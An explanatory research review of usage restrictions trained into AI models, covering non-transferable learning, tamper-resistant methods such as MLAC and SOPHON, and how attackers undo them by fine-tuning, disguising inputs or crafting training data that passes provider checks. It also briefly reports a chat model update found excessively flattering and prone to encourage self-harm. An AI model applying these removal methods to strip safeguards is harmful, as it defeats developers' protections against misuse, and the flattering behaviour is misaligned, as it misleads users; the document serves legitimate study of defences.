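# Can usage restrictions built into trained AI models withstand adversaries?

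## What a usage restriction is and what an attacker can do to it

A usage restriction is a limit that a developer builds into a trained model so that the model works for one purpose and fails or refuses outside it. Licences and filters in the surrounding software also restrict use, but people can ignore a licence, and anyone who has a copy of the model can remove a filter.

Image classifiers are the simplest case. In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a network to read digits from MNIST, a standard research collection, but to fail on digits that the US Postal Service had scanned from envelopes. An ordinary network trained on MNIST read 98.9% of the MNIST digits correctly and 86.4% of the envelope digits, since digits look much the same in both collections. The restricted network read 97.9% of the MNIST digits correctly but only 14.5% of the envelope digits,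 compared with about 10% for random guessing.

The authorised domain is the data, task or user for which the developer wants the model to work, in this case MNIST. The restricted domain is where the developer wants it to fail, in this case the envelope digits. Papers often call these "source" and "target". The barrier is the training or editing that causes this failure. An owner who sells such a model needs the figure to stay at 14.5% after a customer has modified the model, which is much harder than getting it to 14.5% in the first place.

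### Restrictions by data, task, user and request

Restriction by domain, as in the digit case, mostly serves owners who want to protect a product. Wang and colleagues point out that a good model is expensive to make, and that earlier locks, which encrypted the model with a secret key or tied it to one device, controlled only who could run it. A customer with the key could use the model on any data. The barrier Wang and colleagues propose limits which data the model works on. They also suggest a use that has little to do with revenue, in which a company trains a recommendation system on adults' data and keeps it from working for teenagers.

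Restriction by task is meant to stop people from retraining a general model for something harmful. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted a small language model that could still identify a person's profession from a short biography but couldn't easily be adapted to identify their gender. The gender task stood in for tools that a government might use to pick out members of a minority. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, worried that people would adapt image models to infer sexual orientation or to generate violent and sexually explicit pictures.

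Restrictions by user again rely on a key, and both motives appear. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) considers chatbot subscriptions and proposes that customers pay to unlock single features such as mathematics or coding. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing a model that behaves normally for everyone but gives authorised users additional knowledge, such as advanced virology or material from licensed data. The key is a set of instructions for rearranging about 5% of the model's internal numbers. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a harsher lock, in which the owner corrupts a small set of sensitive numbers and the whole model is useless until the key restores them.

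The most familiar usage restriction is refusal. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and users look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer used training or filters to block.

These kinds of restriction overlap, though they have separate literatures. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, observe that a developer could treat harmless requests as the authorised domain and harmful ones as the restricted domain, and then apply the image methods to language models. The methods are therefore comparable in principle, but the evidence carries over less easily because much of the image work uses small networks that classify small images.

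### Training, retraining and released weights

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, of which a large language model has billions. Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is on its examples, and this measure is the loss. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A training step then moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

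new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a weight of 0.50, a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The weights jump past good values if the learning rate is too high, and training is very slow or gets stuck if it is too low.

Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a smaller set of data. It takes little compute because the weights already hold most of what the new task needs. Developers and attackers both use it. A developer builds a typical barrier by lowering the loss on authorised data and raising it on restricted data, and an attacker fine-tunes the model to lower the restricted loss again. Some defences try to slow the attack. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains that where the loss curves sharply, only a small learning rate is stable, so the attacker needs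 more steps.

All of this requires access to the weights, which depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. The NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency, uses a definition of dangerous "dual-use" models that applies even when the developer releases the model with technical safeguards.

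A developer does not always control who gets a model's weights. Meta gave its Llama model only to people who agreed to its terms, but Henderson and colleagues recount that it soon appeared on BitTorrent. They conclude that developers should plan for the weights becoming available to everyone.

### What the attacker holds

Attacks can be roughly ranked by what they require. A claim that a barrier "holds" means little unless we know which attackers it holds against.

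The attacker with the least access can only send inputs and read outputs, like anyone who uses a model through a website. This is called black-box access. Such an attacker can still alter the inputs. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*, trained a separate network to make restricted pictures look like authorised ones. They used 1% of the authorised data, some unlabelled restricted pictures and the protected model's output scores. On one pair of picture collections, this raised the model's accuracy on restricted pictures from 9.8% to 61.4%.

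A fine-tuning service gives an attacker the next level of access. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains the model and keeps the weights on its own machines. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) still counts this as black-box access because everything goes through the defender. The provider can screen the uploads and repair the model after training. However, screening has gaps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists several known ways to compose training data that passes the provider's checks and still undoes the safeguards.

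The remaining rungs all assume white-box access, in which the attacker holds the weights, and they differ in the data that goes with them. Hong and colleagues distinguish these cases:

- The attacker has a little authorised data. Any paying customer is in this position.
- The attacker has restricted data without labels: a pile of pictures, say, with no record of what each one shows. Most people who want to misuse a classifier have this much, since these are the pictures they want classified.
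- The attacker has restricted data with labels, and can simply train on the forbidden task. Hong and colleagues call this a strong assumption that may not always hold in practice.

In Hong and colleagues' tests of the original non-transferable method, the attackers with the most useful data did not do the most damage. Accuracy on restricted data started at 9.9%. The best attack raised it to 44.3% with authorised data, 52.8% with unlabelled restricted data, and only 37.8% with labelled restricted data. Labels cannot have hurt the attacker, who can ignore them, so the explanation must be that the researchers tried only four basic kinds of fine-tuning with labelled restricted data and cleverer attacks with the other two kinds of data. With authorised data, the same four kinds of fine-tuning left accuracy at about 10%, and a fifth attack, designed against this sort of barrier, raised it to 44.3%.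 Low accuracy after an attack may therefore mean either that the barrier is strong or that the attack was weak.

### Measuring robustness

For that reason the useful definition of robustness runs over all attacks at once. It is the best performance in the restricted domain that any attack within a given budget can reach. In symbols, following the approach of Henderson and colleagues:

R(θ, B) = the maximum of M(f(θ)) over all attacks f in F(B)

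Here θ is the weights of the model under attack, B is the attacker's budget (data, computing time, training steps and settings tried), F(B) is the set of all attacks that the budget and the attacker's access allow, and M is performance in the restricted domain. A low R means a strong restriction. The model must also still work in the authorised domain, since a developer could otherwise achieve a low R by ruining the whole model.

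Nobody can try every attack, so any measured value of R is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. How close it is to the true value depends on how much effort the testers put into the attacks. Henderson and colleagues gave their simulated attacker 50 attempts at finding good settings. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack on each language model, with 40 attempts per kind, and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than 10%. They added the 10% condition because some attacks produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to help anyone. The toughest opponent in such a test is an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and picks the method and settings that work best against it.

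A value of R has to be compared with a baseline, and there are two natural choices. One is the result of the same attack on the same model without the barrier, which is the most an attacker could hope for. The other is the result of doing without the model, usually by training a new one from scratch on the same data. Deng and colleagues treat training from scratch as the attacker's worst case, because an attacker who finds the protected model less useful than an untrained one will drop it. They count any result between the two baselines as partial success for the attacker.

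In a hypothetical example, a firm sells a classifier that distinguishes ten bird species in daylight photographs. It sells a night-camera version separately, so it builds a barrier against infrared pictures into the daylight version. An attacker has the daylight version's weights, 500 labelled infrared pictures and one day on one graphics card.

| What the attacker does | Accuracy on infrared pictures |
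|---|---|
| Uses the protected model as it is | 12% |
| Retrains its last layer | 30% |
| Retrains the whole network with standard settings | 48% |
| Retrains the whole network with the best of 40 settings | 76% |
| Trains a new network from scratch | 55% |
| Fine-tunes the same model without the barrier | 90% |

The robustness figure is 76%, the best result of any attack on the protected model. The unprotected model gives the attacker an advantage of 35 points (90 minus 55), and the protected model still gives 21 (76 minus 55), or 60% of that advantage. If the firm had stopped testing after the third row, it would have reported 48%, less than a new network achieves, and concluded that stealing its model gives an attacker no advantage.

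The attacker's budget matters as much as the method of attack. If the attacker has 50,000 labelled infrared pictures, training from scratch might reach 91%, compared with 94% for the unprotected model. Even a perfect barrier would then lower the attacker's result by at most three points. For such cases, Henderson and colleagues suggest fixing the level of performance and measuring how much computing the attacker saves by starting from the released model. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* similarly distinguishes strong resistance, where no amount of fine-tuning makes the model harmful, from weak resistance, where making it harmful takes more steps than the attacker's budget allows.

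Both that paper and Rosati and colleagues leave out attackers who can afford to train a comparable model from scratch. No barrier built into the protected model could stop these attackers, since they don't need that model.

### Four views, and where they part

Some researchers, including Deng and colleagues and Henderson and colleagues, think developers can train barriers into a model that resist retraining, ideally making them as hard to remove as it would be to train a new model from scratch. Others would rather leave the restricted ability out from the beginning, mainly by filtering the training data, because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it; Casper and colleagues set out the case for this. Sceptics think nobody can secure released weights, and Rosati and colleagues prove that a knowledgeable attacker can undo a broad class of defences, including their own, by making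 the model somewhat larger. A fourth view is that a provider can enforce restrictions that can't be built into weights by keeping the model on its own machines, where it can check who is using it, monitor what they do and cut them off.

The disagreement is partly about what a barrier does inside the model. If it only hides an ability, a short fine-tuning run should bring the ability back, while an ability the model never had should take longer to teach. The disagreement is also about whose tests to believe. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, inventors of defences often report that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but in tests run by people who did not design the defence, the best withstood several hundred.

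Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful defence. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can at most make the attacker's work onerous. Whether that is enough depends on who the attacker is and what else they could use. Relying on a service to protect a model also has a weakness, because the attack by Xiang and colleagues on pictures did not change the weights. With the same 1% of authorised data, an attack that did change them reached 27.2%, less than half the result of the attack by Xiang and colleagues.

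## Training a model to work in only one domain

One argument for training a limit into a model is that other protections have weaknesses. A watermark, a hidden pattern that lets an owner recognise a stolen model, helps only after the theft. Secret keys can leak, and customers who have them can use the model on any data. A server can check every request, but many models don't run on servers. *Non-transferable Pruning* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a smart camera with a face-recognition network on board. Whoever buys the camera has the network's weights and could retrain them to make deepfakes.

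Non-transferable learning trains a model to stay accurate in an authorised domain while lowering its accuracy in a restricted one. The limit is in the weights, so it stays in place when the model is installed in the camera, and it works offline. It applies to paying customers as well as thieves, and Wang and colleagues add that it still applies after a key has leaked. The loss of accuracy also looks small, at one point on MNIST in their digit example.

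### The loss, and why it needs a cap

Suppose the developer has labelled pictures from both domains. The developer can lower the authorised loss and raise the restricted loss in one go by subtracting the restricted loss from the quantity to minimise:

minimise L_auth(θ) − λ · L_restr(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and λ is a positive number that sets how important failure in the restricted domain is relative to success in the authorised one. In their survey, Hong and colleagues treat most existing methods as variants of this formula.

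Training with the formula as it stands can ruin the model. A common loss for a single picture is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. This loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero, so training can always lower the total by making the restricted answers even worse. The invented figures below compare two ten-class models with λ = 0.1, one that is useful and one that only guesses on authorised pictures.

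| Model | Authorised loss | Restricted loss | Total without a cap | Total with the subtracted term capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.05 | 10 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| Ruined | 2.30 | 50 | −2.70 | 1.30 |

Without the cap, the ruined model has the lower total, and training heads towards it. The extra restricted loss buys the developer nothing, because at a loss of 10 the model already gives the correct label a probability of about 0.00005. Wang and colleagues therefore begin with a capped version:

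L = L_auth − min(β, α · L_restr), with α = 0.1 and β = 1.0

Once the subtracted term reaches β it is a constant with a gradient of zero, and further training steps only reduce the authorised loss.

### Pushing the features apart

In an image classifier, a feature extractor turns the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a much smaller classifier predicts the label from them. Wang and colleagues worried that the capped loss might change only the smaller classifier. Envelope digits would then still produce much the same features as MNIST digits, and anyone with a few labelled envelope digits could retrain the smaller classifier to make the model work on them again.

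They wanted the features themselves to depend on the domain, which is the reverse of what most researchers on generalisation try to achieve. Their argument uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. For an input x, its features z, its label y and its domain n, they prove that

I(z; x) − I(z; y | n) ≥ I(z; n)

The right-hand side is how much information the features carry about the domain, and the left-hand side is an upper bound on it. Training that reduces the information the features carry about the label within a domain can raise this bound, but raising the bound does not by itself increase the right-hand side. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add a term that directly pushes the two sets of features apart.

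The term is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, a distance between two collections of points. Let a and a′ be the features of random authorised pictures, and r and r′ those of random restricted pictures. Then

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] − 2 E[k(a, r)] + E[k(r, r′)], where k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²)

E means the average over all pairs. The function k measures similarity: it is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. The formula therefore adds the similarity within each collection and subtracts twice the similarity between them. (Textbooks usually call this quantity the square of the MMD.)

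As a toy case, suppose each picture has a single feature, and the two authorised pictures have the values 0 and 1. Pairing each value with itself and with the other gives similarities of 1, 0.37, 0.37 and 1, which average 0.68. The table gives rounded figures for different values of the two restricted pictures.

| Restricted features | Similarity within authorised | Similarity across | Similarity within restricted | MMD |
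|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.68 | 0.005 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| both 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.68 |

Moving the restricted pictures away raises the MMD, and so does squeezing them together, as the last row shows. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025) reports the same pattern in trained models, where restricted inputs form a distinct cluster far from the authorised ones in both the features and the outputs.

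The complete loss of Wang and colleagues is

L = L_auth − min(β, α · L_restr · D), where D = min(β′, α′ · MMD)

with α = α′ = 0.1 and β = β′ = 1.0. They measure both losses by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's predicted probabilities with the correct label. Because the formula multiplies the restricted loss by the distance, the subtracted term stays near zero unless both are large. A model that answers wrongly from unchanged features gains little, and so does one with changed features and correct answers.

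The exact settings matter little on easy data. When Wang and colleagues varied α from 0.01 to 0.5, accuracy on the envelope digits stayed between 14.2% and 14.5%, and accuracy on MNIST never fell below 97.6%. But they used 8,000 restricted pictures and 8,000 authorised ones, so the developer needs a good supply of the data the model should fail on.

### Blocking domains the developer has never seen

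Often the developer can't name the restricted domain in advance, or has no examples of it. The developer then tries to make the model fail on everything except authorised data, and has to invent the domains to block.

Wang and colleagues do this with a generator, a network that learns to produce fake pictures resembling the authorised ones. They retrain it to move the fakes a set distance from the authorised pictures, measured by MMD, while ensuring that a second network can still classify the digit in each fake. They repeat this for five distances. To keep the fakes from all moving in the same direction, they freeze larger and larger parts of the generator, which gives four directions. The fakes then serve as the restricted domain in the loss above.

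For a model authorised on MNIST, this worked about as well as using the real restricted data. Accuracy on MNIST stayed at 98.9%, while accuracy on four other digit datasets fell to between 11.0% and 20.8%. It worked less well for a model authorised on computer-generated digits, which still classified 39.2% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 60.4% for an ordinary network.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style*, replaced the generator with ordinary image editing. They blurred or sharpened the authorised pictures, or inverted their bright tones, and treated the results as restricted. They compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two collections of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with CIFAR-10 as the authorised domain. At 64 by 64 pixels, accuracy on STL-10 was 47.2% with the generator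 and 9.8% with image editing. At 32 by 32 pixels, both approaches did badly. Accuracy was 52.7% with image editing and 63.5% with the generator, slightly more than the 61.6% of a network with no barrier. Evidently, invented domains block a real one only if they differ from the authorised data in the same ways the real one does.

The restriction can also harm legitimate users. Hong and colleagues report in their survey that two of the main methods make a model much worse at handling authorised pictures that have been slightly altered. A customer with a dirty lens might therefore trigger the restriction by accident.

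### What the later methods change

Some later methods don't need the cap because they don't maximise a loss. DSO, for example, gives each restricted picture a specific wrong label, so that a 3 is labelled 4 and a 4 is labelled 5, and then minimises the loss on those labels. That loss can't fall below zero, so training can't push it down without limit. The survey finds that training towards a specific label converges more reliably than training away from the correct one.

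Ding and colleagues raise an objection that applies to wrong labels in particular. A model can have a high restricted loss because its features no longer separate the classes, or because it attaches good features to the wrong labels. In the second case, the features still help an attacker who fine-tunes the model. For example, a network that calls every 3 a 4 can still recognise a 3, and anyone who notices the pattern could correct the answers by subtracting one, without changing the weights.

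CUTI-domain changes the data used to draw the boundary. Xiang and colleagues say it builds an intermediate domain by combining the style of authorised pictures with the content of restricted ones, then trains the model to fail on both this mixture and the restricted pictures. According to their survey, another method, MAP, adds a barrier to an already trained model without needing the original authorised data.

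H-NTL, the method of Hong, Wang and colleagues, separates content from style. In their example, a wildlife park trains a classifier on photographs of camels and sheep in the wild and doesn't want a zoo to use it. In the wild, camels tend to stand in desert and sheep on grass. A method that only pushes the two domains apart may train the network to identify camels by the sand, and to ignore the animal in zoo pictures. The restriction then depends on incidental features of the training photographs, and small changes in the data can disrupt it.

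As a remedy, they first train one network to extract a picture's content and another to extract its style. The content must predict the label, the style must predict the domain, and the two together must be enough to reconstruct the picture. They then train the model they will release to copy the content-based answers on authorised pictures and the style-based answers on restricted ones. Its answer to a restricted picture taken at a zoo therefore reflects the zoo setting and gives little information about the animal.

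The method needs guidance from both style and content. With CIFAR-10 authorised and STL-10 restricted, the full method scored 87.6% on CIFAR-10 and 9.6% on STL-10. Without the guidance from style, the model scored 87.9% and 72.4%, so STL-10 was no longer restricted, and the model did better on it than an ordinary network (67.6%). Without the guidance from content, the model did no better than guessing in either domain.

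Ding and colleagues change the network as well as its training. Their method, NTP, prunes the model, which means setting many of its weights to zero, up to 99% of them by default. They reason that a network with few remaining weights has less spare capacity for a new task. To the usual loss they add a ratio:

spread between the class averages ÷ spread within each class

computed on the features of restricted pictures. Minimising it collapses the classes into one another, which answers their own objection about good features with wrong names.

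Ding and colleagues also score a barrier differently. They plot accuracy in the restricted domain against the number of labelled restricted pictures the attacker has, with one curve for the protected model after fine-tuning and another for a network trained from scratch. The score is the area between the curves, and a positive score means that the protected model still helps the attacker. With MNIST authorised and the envelope digits restricted, the original method scored 0.23, CUTI-domain 2.03 and NTP −0.47. NTP averaged −0.54 over all pairs of collections, but it failed between house numbers and computer-generated digits, which look alike, scoring about 0.5 whichever was authorised. Ding and colleagues also warn that NTP is sensitive to its settings. The scores come from their own fine-tuning runs, so they too are only lower bounds on an attacker's success.

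Style and content are harder to edit separately in text than in pictures. *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification* (Zeng and Lu, 2022) uses MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from several kinds of writing, where the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from the other. Its method, UNTL, needs restricted text but no labels for it. UNTL uses MMD to push the domains' features apart and adds a small classifier that predicts a text's domain from its features, which trains the extractor to keep the domains distinct.

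*Source Models Leak What They Shouldn't* (2026) studies a related problem in domain adaptation, the practice of fitting a trained model to a new kind of data. It scores methods by the adapted model's accuracy in the new domain, measured separately on data the model should handle and data it should not.

### Accuracy before any attack

Inventors report mostly good results for their own methods, but they used different datasets and settings. For their survey, Hong and colleagues trained five methods under the same conditions on nine groups of image datasets. The table shows four of the methods, giving each one's accuracy on the authorised domain and then on the restricted domain. CUPI-domain is closely related to CUTI-domain.

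| Collections | No barrier | Original method | CUTI-domain | H-NTL | CUPI-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 97.7 / 56.0 | 95.6 / 12.2 | 97.0 / 9.5 | 97.5 / 9.6 | 96.7 / 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10 and STL-10 | 88.2 / 65.7 | 83.9 / 9.9 | 85.1 / 10.7 | 87.2 / 9.9 | 86.0 / 11.3 |
| VisDA | 86.8 / 37.7 | 82.0 / 10.9 | 85.3 / 8.9 | 86.5 / 8.6 | 84.6 / 8.2 |
| VLCS | 79.9 / 56.9 | 78.0 / 27.1 | 78.3 / 26.7 | 79.2 / 42.7 | 77.5 / 29.5 |
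| Office-Home | 66.4 / 36.9 | 64.8 / 32.4 | 56.7 / 17.8 | 51.1 / 17.0 | 11.6 / 2.3 |
| DomainNet | 45.6 / 9.9 | 7.6 / 1.4 | 14.0 / 2.0 | 33.3 / 2.1 | 0.8 / 0.3 |
| Average of all nine | 83.0 / 43.0 | 76.3 / 14.8 | 76.9 / 12.2 | 79.0 / 15.3 | 69.6 / 10.4 |

On the first three rows, which have ten or twelve classes, the methods work as claimed. Restricted accuracy falls to roughly the level of guessing, while authorised accuracy falls by less than five points, and by at most one point with H-NTL.

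Office-Home and DomainNet are harder datasets. Office-Home has 65 kinds of everyday object, shown in photographs, drawings and clip art, and DomainNet has 345 classes. On Office-Home, the original method preserves accuracy on the authorised domain but hardly reduces it on the restricted one. H-NTL halves restricted accuracy but also lowers authorised accuracy by 15 points. On DomainNet, CUPI-domain has only 0.8% authorised accuracy, so the model is useless even on the domain it is meant for.

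The survey also gives each method an overall score, the average of authorised accuracy and restricted error. On DomainNet, an ordinary network with no barrier has an authorised accuracy of 45.6% and a restricted error of 90.1%, so it scores 67.9. All five methods score lower, including H-NTL at 65.6 and the original method at 53.1. There was little to block, since the ordinary network classified only 9.9% of restricted pictures correctly.

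The test conditions explain part of this. The researchers shrank every picture to 64 by 64 pixels and used a fairly old type of network, which reached only 45.6% on DomainNet without any barrier. The choice of domains matters too. In the H-NTL paper, Hong and colleagues tested one pair from Office-Home, with product photographs authorised and clip art restricted. Their network scored 76.4% on the photographs and 6.7% on the clip art, compared with 75.6% and 31.6% for an ordinary network. The survey's average over several Office-Home pairs is far worse. A developer whose task is more complex than recognising digits therefore can't assume that accuracy will drop by only one point, as it did on digits, and should measure the drop on the exact pair of domains involved.

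### A secret mark as permit or proof of ownership

Wang and colleagues also create the authorised and restricted domains from a single collection by adding a faint pattern to some of the pictures. The pattern adds a fixed amount of red to every pixel whose row or column number is even.

To make a model require the pattern, the developer treats pictures that carry it as authorised. The restricted domain consists of the same pictures without the pattern, plus generated pictures with and without it. A model trained this way on MNIST correctly classified 98.5% of digits marked with the pattern and 11.6% of unmarked ones. Adding the pattern to pictures from other collections usually didn't improve accuracy, but there were exceptions. A model authorised for marked digits on coloured backgrounds correctly classified 42.7% of marked MNIST digits.

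The permit works like a password added to each picture. Wang and colleagues leave open whether an outsider could forge it, but this looks easy, since anyone who obtains a picture with and without the pattern can recover the pattern by subtracting one from the other. Zeng and Lu's text model instead fails in the restricted domain until the user supplies a key, either a secret prompt or a small add-on module, that restores its performance there.

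To prove ownership, the developer instead trains the model to fail on marked pictures. An ordinary MNIST network correctly classifies 99.5% of digits with or without the mark. A network trained this way correctly classifies 98.9% of unmarked digits but 10.2% of marked ones. An owner who suspects theft can send both kinds of picture to the suspect model and compare its answers, without seeing its weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious developer could use the same technique to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a released model fail on demand.

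The original claim of robustness comes from tests on these ownership models. Wang and colleagues tried six methods of removing watermarks. Four fine-tuned the model for 200 passes over 30% of the training data, one wrote a new watermark over the old one, and one set 70% of the weights to zero. Accuracy on marked pictures never rose above 16.3%. Zeroing the weights did more harm to performance on authorised data, with accuracy on unmarked house numbers falling from 89.0% to 56.7%.

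The survey summarises this as resistance to attackers who hold up to 30% of the authorised data. That describes the tests fairly, but they covered a faint red pattern rather than a second collection of pictures, and the six methods were general tools for removing planted behaviour from a network. An attack designed for non-transferable models later overcame the restriction with less than 10% of the authorised data.

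## Training a model to resist retraining

Non-transferable learning sets a model's accuracy at release, and its loss has no term for the effect of further training. Deng and colleagues tested the original method on a network with ImageNette (photographs in ten easy classes) as its authorised domain and CIFAR-10 as its restricted domain. At release, the network classified 10.3% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, about the level of guessing. After 20 passes over labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, it reached 84.4%, compared with 84.8% for a network without the restriction after the same training.

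Some researchers therefore accept that attackers will retrain the model, and train it to resist. Henderson and colleagues began this line of work. They argue that licences do little against people in countries that won't enforce them, and that restricting access to one model achieves little once an equally capable one is public. As a last line of defence, they want adapting the weights to a blocked task to take more data or computing than starting from scratch. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, add that developers may be legally liable for a lack of reasonable care if they release a model that others can easily turn to serious harm.

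Henderson and colleagues measure this by the attacker's advantage over training a new network, which was 21 points in the bird case. They average this advantage over different numbers of examples and count blocking as successful if the average is zero or less. Their experiments don't measure how much computation the attacker saves.

### The simulated attack

The methods that follow this idea share an algorithm. In each round, the developer

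1. copies the model's current weights;
2. fine-tunes the copy on restricted data for K steps, as an attacker would (the inner loop);
3. measures how well the copy now does on restricted examples that the simulated attack did not use;
4. returns to the original weights and changes them so that the same attack would end with a worse result, while also training on authorised data (the outer loop).

The developer then discards the copy and starts again. In symbols, the aim is to

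minimise L_auth(θ) − λ · L_restr(A_K(θ))

where A_K(θ) stands for the weights after K steps of attack. With K = 0 this is the basic formula of non-transferable learning. The technique comes from meta-learning, where researchers look for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. Here the developer looks for weights from which it learns one task badly.

Step 4 takes a lot of computation to do exactly, because a change in the original weights alters every later step of the attack. Deng et al. and Tamirisa et al. approximate the step by computing the gradient at the attacked copy and applying it to the original weights, as if the attack had shifted the weights by a fixed amount.

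A toy model with three weights shows one round. A shared weight v produces a feature. The model uses a weight a to answer the authorised question with a·v, and the attacker adds a weight r to answer the restricted one with r·v. The correct answer to both is 1, and each loss is the squared error. At first v = 1, a = 1 and r = 0, so the authorised loss is 0 and the restricted loss is 1.

- The developer runs two attack steps on a copy, with a learning rate of 0.25. The first raises r to 0.5. The second raises r to 0.75 and v to 1.125.
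- The copy now answers the restricted question with 0.75 × 1.125 = 0.84, so the restricted loss has fallen from 1 to 0.024.
- The gradient of that loss with respect to v is −0.234, which means that a smaller v would make the attacked copy worse.
- The developer goes back to the original weights. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, v falls by 0.117 to 0.883. The authorised loss has a gradient of zero in this round and changes nothing.

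In later rounds, the simulated attacks keep pushing *v* down, and training on authorised data raises *a* to compensate. Suppose *v* eventually reaches 0.1 and *a* reaches 10.

| Model | Authorised loss | Restricted loss at release | Restricted loss after two attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: v = 1, a = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.024 |
| After one round: v = 0.883, a = 1 | 0.014 | 1 | 0.077 |
| After many rounds: v = 0.1, a = 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.975 |

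All three models look equally well protected at release, and only the simulated attack shows the difference between them. When v is small, the attacker's gradient is also small, so each step achieves little. But the model can still learn the restricted task. If the attacker continues with the last model, the restricted loss falls to 0.04 after eight steps and 0.001 after nine.

### Blocking a task in a small language model

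Henderson and colleagues call their version meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC. They strengthen the simulated attacker by training its final layer and learning rate to make the attack succeed, while training the rest of the network to make it fail.

MLAC also guards against a model that learns good features but attaches them to the wrong labels. In a task with two answers, such a model would always give the wrong one. Before measuring the loss, MLAC readjusts the simulated attacker's outputs to fit the correct labels as well as possible, so the developer gains nothing from swapped labels.

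The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and short professional biographies. Henderson and colleagues replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" because, with the original pronouns, even a network with random weights could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. A trained model would then have given an attacker little advantage for MLAC to remove. After 50,000 rounds of MLAC, an attacker who fine-tuned the blocked model to identify gender did about as well as one who started from random weights, at every amount of data tested. A version of the training without the simulated attack made no visible difference to the attacker's results. MLAC needed to simulate only 16 steps of fine-tuning, even though the test attacker could take up to 1,000.

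The blocked model could still identify professions, and it learned to do so from a few examples better than ordinary BERT-tiny did. Henderson and colleagues note that this comparison favours MLAC, because the MLAC model had already trained on professions. They did not test whether the blocked model could learn other harmless tasks, or whether it resisted attacks that add small trainable modules to the network. The experiment used only one pair of tasks and one tiny model, so it shows that such weights can exist but provides little evidence about larger models.

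### SOPHON: images

Deng and colleagues apply the algorithm to image models in a method called SOPHON. It alternates between rounds that suppress simulated fine-tuning and rounds of ordinary training on authorised data. Each simulated attack lasts 50 steps. The developer varies its learning rate and the number of images per step, and sometimes resets the final layer first, as an attacker might.

SOPHON also replaces the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label, because training is unstable when it tries to raise this loss. The gradient with respect to the model's score for the correct label has size 1 − p, which grows as the model gets worse. At p = 0.01 it is 0.99, so training keeps making large changes to a model that already fails. SOPHON instead minimises −log(1 − p), whose gradient has size p, or only 0.01 at the same point, so training stabilises.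 An alternative loss pushes the model towards giving every label the same probability. It needs no labelled data and blocks every classification task on the restricted pictures, whereas −log(1 − p) blocks only one, such as identifying race from faces.

The main test continues the example with ImageNette and CIFAR-10. The attacker retrains the whole network.

| Starting point | ImageNette accuracy at release | CIFAR-10 accuracy at release | CIFAR-10 accuracy after 20 passes |
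|---|---|---|---|
| New network | – | – | 62.7% |
| No barrier | 99.6% | 9.3% | 84.8% |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2% | 10.3% | 84.4% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 10.0% | 15.2% |

At 15.2% accuracy, the SOPHON model is much less useful to the attacker than a new network. But this test used only one optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. With three other optimisers, accuracy was still rising after 20 passes, so Deng and colleagues trained for 30 more. Accuracy reached 78.8% with Adadelta and 75.6% with Adam, and averaged 49.8% with Adagrad, though the Adagrad runs varied greatly. The researchers report that a persistent attacker can do 10% to 13% better than by training from scratch, with about ten times the effort.

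If robustness is measured by the most successful attack, SOPHON's figure on CIFAR-10 is 78.8%, not 15.2%. The use of optimisers that SOPHON doesn't simulate can't be the whole explanation, because it does simulate Adam. The length of the attack is a more likely cause, because the simulation covers 50 steps and the longer tests ran for about 12,500.

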